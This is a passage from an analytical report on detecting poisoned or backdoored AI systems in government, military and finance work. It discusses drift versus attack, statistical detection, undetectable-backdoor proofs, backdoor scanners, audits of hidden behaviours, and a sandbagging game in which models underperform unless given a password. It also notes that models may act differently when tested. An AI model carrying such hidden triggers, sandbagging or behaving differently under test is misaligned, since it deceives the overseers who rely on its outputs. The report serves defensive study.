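| Finance | Strong for prices and fraud losses, weak for rejected borrowers | Moderate | Strong in markets, unless competitors use similar models | Moderate, because new models may learn from old lending decisions |

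The premise is therefore weakest for market prices and routine supplies, because someone soon counts the money or the ammunition. It is strongest for intelligence on closed countries and for services that people do not know they have missed, as happened when a health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

In the Netherlands and Michigan, by contrast, the harm accumulated for years even though people who had been wrongly accused complained. The link between their complaints and the officials who could have changed the system failed, and better detection software would not have repaired it.

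Replacing the model can limit accumulation even where the other corrections are weak, but only if the new model does not inherit the old one's error. Suppose a model's error grows by 1 percentage point a month and the agency replaces the model every year. If each new model starts with no error, the error never exceeds 12%. If each inherits half of its predecessor's error through the agency's archive, the yearly peak climbs towards 24%. To prevent this, the agency would need to remove the old model's outputs from the archive before training a replacement, which it can do only if someone labelled them when they were written.

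## Telling corruption from ordinary error

When a model's accuracy falls, people usually suspect drift first. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, a guide that includes a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model.

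The rule assumes that attackers want large effects quickly. It would fail against the attacks Hershkovitz describes, in which an adversary keeps the damage slow enough to pass for "natural drift". It could also raise false alarms, because ordinary drift can also be sudden. One of the guide's examples of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, which could change a model's outputs overnight. Blake points out in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that the Covid-19 pandemic quickly changed how investors behaved, and that such events can make a model obsolete.

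A better test is to run last year's cases through the system again. Drift comes from changes in the world, so it cannot change the score that an unaltered model gives to an old case. If the scores have changed and nobody has officially updated the system, something has altered the model, its settings or the data it looks up. If the scores are the same, the model has not changed, although it may have been corrupted before the agency started using it. The test is much less informative after retraining, which is supposed to change the scores. Retraining is also the usual remedy for drift. Blake, whose company sells data-checking systems to the military, warns that retraining can build weeks or months of bad data into the new model.

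Outcomes could settle whether an output was corrupted or simply mistaken, but a bad loan may take years to fail, and a judgement about a closed country may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. Hershkovitz overstates the problem with the example of a satellite classifier that nobody can check, because ground radars and telescopes also track satellites, and an operator can test the classifier on its own country's satellites. Neither method would reliably reveal the purpose of an adversary's satellite.

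### How many cases it takes

Even when outcomes are available, a small skew takes many cases to detect. In the earlier home-care example, a fault reduced the share of one district's applicants who got care from 10% to 8.4%. The number of cases needed in each group to tell two rates apart is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size (statisticians call this 80% power). For the district:

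n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.090 + 0.077) / 0.016² ≈ 5,100

If the district and a comparison group each have 500 applicants a month, the agency will need about ten months of data. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Rates compared | Cases needed in each group | Time at 500 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | Under 1 month |
| 10% and 8.4% | 5,100 | 10 months |
| 10% and 9.2% | 21,300 | 3½ years |
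| 10% and 8.4%, while monitoring 100 districts | 12,200 | 2 years |

Detection takes longer in the last row because the agency must use a much stricter significance level for each district. If it tested 100 sound districts at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms. The stricter level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. Even with the extra time, the agency would miss one in five real skews of this size.

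The agency could find the fault much faster if it had kept an earlier version of the software that it trusted and ran the same applications through both versions. The fault would change the decision for about 1.65% of the district's applicants, always to their disadvantage. If changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. About 480 applications would give the agency an 80% chance of finding at least six changed decisions, so it could finish in a month. This works only if the older version does not have the same fault.

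### Wrong, skewed, deliberate, and by whom

A difference between two districts does not prove that anything is wrong, since one may have less need. An investigator has to establish four things, each with different evidence: whether the outputs are wrong, whether the errors run in one direction, whether somebody intended this, and who it was.

An investigator must check an output against ground truth to show that it is wrong, for example by reassessing an applicant or visiting a building on a target list. Showing a skew takes many such checks. Investigators could have used Michigan's weekly pay records to test for both error and skew.

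Evidence of intent comes mostly from people and files, such as access logs, altered records, messages or payments. Outputs can sometimes help too, because an accident is unlikely to make a model give one fixed, harmful response to one obscure phrase. But a fault that appears only under certain conditions does not prove an attack. The flaws that CrowdStrike found in code that DeepSeek generated, for example, may have been a side effect of political training.

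Identifying the attacker is even harder. Hershkovitz considers the methods for tracing corruption to its source immature and notes that states can work through contractors and other intermediaries. If the false material came from a public website that anyone could edit, investigators cannot tell from the model's parameters who wrote it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for such attacks. According to the OECD's summary (2026), it covers the stage at which an attack takes place and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help investigators describe a suspected attack and work out who could have carried it out, but they do not help much in deciding whether there was an attack, because they assume there was one.

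An agency can act before it has all four answers. It can withdraw an output as soon as it knows the output is wrong, as US officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. Retaliation against a foreign government requires much stronger evidence. In an article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Shaza Arif (2025) warns that corrupted data could cause unintended escalation. Blaming a rival for an accident could do the same.

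### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Security researchers call deliberate dormant corruption a "backdoor". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain conditions no practical test can find one. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an application very slightly so that the model approves it.

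If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any model of this kind. The bank could not feasibly find even one application that the sound and backdoored versions would treat differently. If the bank can also inspect the model's parameters and training data, the proof covers only two kinds of model, both far simpler than a modern language model.

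The proofs assume that whoever trains the model is dishonest and that certain mathematical problems, like those that protect digital signatures, are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. They concern models that sort cases into categories rather than write text. The result rules out a general guarantee that testing will find every backdoor, but it does not show that existing government systems contain backdoors.

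It also has little bearing on an outsider who can only supply false training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples cannot get the same protection. If a set of labelled examples can train a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with a similar set can train another model to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

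The defender in Kaneko's proof has full access to the model and as many examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Getting those examples may be the hardest part, especially if the trigger has never appeared. The proof also concerns identifying the trigger, which is a different task from detecting that a model has one. Even so, the two papers together suggest that an agency should worry more about a dishonest supplier than about strangers who post false material online.

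Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A customer could require proof that the supplier trained the model honestly, but this is expensive and works only if the customer already knows how to train it. Further training may not help, because one of their backdoors survives it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the tiny changes that activate a backdoor, but the customer must know roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

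### What scanners and auditors find

Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to look for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that normally gave the right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, but agreed with the user if the prompt contained a hidden phrase. Without the phrase, their accuracy stayed at about 88%.

Researchers have therefore built tools that look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies partly on the tendency of corrupted models to memorise and repeat the data used to corrupt them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that had fixed outputs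 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have. Microsoft's scanner also needs the model's files, so an agency that rents a model over the internet cannot use it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, whereas a subtle skew in intelligence summaries would produce different words every time. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

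Later tests suggest that some models' output shows very little sign of corruption. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a hidden behaviour wrote 512 passages freely, and only one related to that behaviour. *TARE* (2026) reports that another corrupted model, whose backdoor worked every time, showed no sign of it in 100,000 samples generated without the trigger. Neither test was a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, which prompts models in a particular way and also looks for other signs.

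The type of trigger also affects what a defender can learn. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a search could recover single-word triggers but could only roughly identify triggers based on meaning. In one model, a trigger about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of attempts. This makes it easier to set off such a backdoor by chance but harder to tell what the attacker was targeting. In tests on models that interpret images, *EntropyScan* (2026) found that detection improved as the attacks became more reliable, which suggests that weak effects are the hardest to find.

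Auditors can also question a model and look for odd behaviour, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of deferring to users. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

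The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It gave little or no advantage on the hardest models, which had learned from examples and then been strongly trained not to admit the behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is less capable than newer ones, so a better investigator might find more. But every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

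*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. Sandbagging, a hidden form of degradation, means deliberately performing below one's ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were sound but had harmless quirks, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to tell them apart. It classified only one correctly, flagging all three sound models and missing one of the sandbagging ones. After 80 more hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

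The exercise involved only five models and one team of investigators, too few to give a reliable error rate. It does show that honest investigators can find apparent evidence of sandbagging in a sound model. Repairing the models was easier than diagnosing them. Further training on a single correct example of a task restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that task. An agency could therefore apply such training to every model it buys without first deciding which ones are suspect. However, the training requires known correct answers, which many intelligence questions do not have.

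### What each remedy can catch

In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged federal agencies, defence contractors and infrastructure operators to review the NSA guide. Provenance records are central to that guide. It recommends a signed log that staff can add to but not delete from, and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. These measures can reveal tampering that occurs after an agency has recorded the data, and can help the agency find every model that used a bad source.

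Checks that data is authentic and unaltered cannot show that it was true in the first place. The target database entry for the school in Minab was wrong, although it was apparently authentic and unaltered. A provenance record could still have helped by showing how long ago someone had last checked the entry against new evidence. The NSA guide acknowledges that labels recording a file's origin do not establish whether its content is true, and calls the filtering of false training data a "best-effort endeavor".

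One of the guide's suggestions could backfire. For web data, it advises developers to rely on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if it appears on many websites. This protects against an attacker who controls a few sites. But the Pravda network publishes the same claims on hundreds of sites, so a developer would first need to know which sites were independent.

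Known-answer tests are cases for which the agency already knows the answer, mixed in with ordinary work. They can reveal both degradation and skew, and they give results immediately. But they can miss a fault if few of them cover the affected subject, or if none contains the trigger for a dormant fault. The agency should keep the answers out of training data and make the tests look like normal work, since models may behave differently when they detect a test.

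Comparing different models can catch a fault that affects only one of them, even when nobody knows the right answer. The NSA guide recommends combining several distinct models for this reason. The benefit is smaller if their errors are correlated. Arif recommends that armed forces use different and independent channels, so that an attack on one does not disable the rest. A radar and a camera are more independent than two models analyzing the same photograph. When two systems disagree, the agency still has to find out which is wrong, and often neither is corrupted.

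Parallel human work, in which staff handle some cases without seeing the AI's output, catches errors that all the models share. But it covers too few cases to reveal small skews quickly. If staff decide 200 cases a year and accept 10% of them, the acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points in either direction, far more than the 1.6-point skew in the district. In combat, Arif notes, putting a person back into the process can sacrifice the speed for which the armed forces bought the software.

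Hershkovitz recommends simulations that show analysts and leaders how poisoned information could affect a crisis. In one such exercise, an agency could give staff 100 plausible outputs, ten of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones they accept and how many right ones they reject. Counting only the wrong ones they catch would reward people for rejecting everything. Some exercises should include a rumour of corruption but no corrupted outputs. These exercises would show which reviewers and procedures are likely to let a bad output through, but not whether the agency's real system is corrupted.

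### The cost of suspicion

Trusting a corrupted system and abandoning a sound one are both dangerous. Like Hershkovitz, Blake warns that doubts about data could push the military back to the slower methods that AI is meant to replace. An adversary might therefore benefit from falsely claiming to have poisoned a system.

Suppose a system gives commanders wrong advice 2% of the time when it is sound and 10% when it is corrupted, while officers working without it are wrong 5% of the time. If a commander believes a false claim and switches the system off, there will be 30 extra mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. If the claim is true and the commander ignores it, there will be 50 extra. Let q be the probability that the system is corrupted. Keeping it leads to fewer mistakes as long as:

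2% × (1 − q) + 10% × q < 5%

This is true when q is below 37.5%, so under these assumptions a mild suspicion does not justify giving up the system. The answer changes if a corrupted system's errors do more harm than ordinary ones, perhaps because an enemy chose them. If each does five times as much harm, the commander should stop using the system once q passes about 6%.

A rumour that a system has been poisoned should hardly change q, the probability that it is corrupted. If an adversary would claim to have poisoned the system whether or not it had, the claim is no evidence either way. An alarm from a scanner is better evidence, but it can be false. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about an even chance of doing the same. Suppose an agency used such a scanner on 1,000 models, ten of them corrupted, and it detected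 88% of the corrupted ones. It would correctly flag about nine models and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be corrupted. A 15% chance of corruption is enough to stop using a model if its errors could be five times as harmful as usual, but not if they would be ordinary mistakes.

The commander also has options between full trust and none. Staff could stop using the system for the subject in doubt, return to an earlier version, or require independent confirmation before any irreversible action. Confirmation makes most sense for a strike on a fixed target such as a building, and less for a warning of incoming missiles, when waiting may kill more people than a false alarm would.

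Officials may have reasons of their own to allege poisoning. An agency that has wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud would probably find a foreign attack less embarrassing than a bad rule it wrote itself. Because a run of bad outputs is not enough to show intent, outsiders could reasonably ask the agency for stronger evidence before it makes such a claim, such as an altered file or a trigger that investigators can reproduce.
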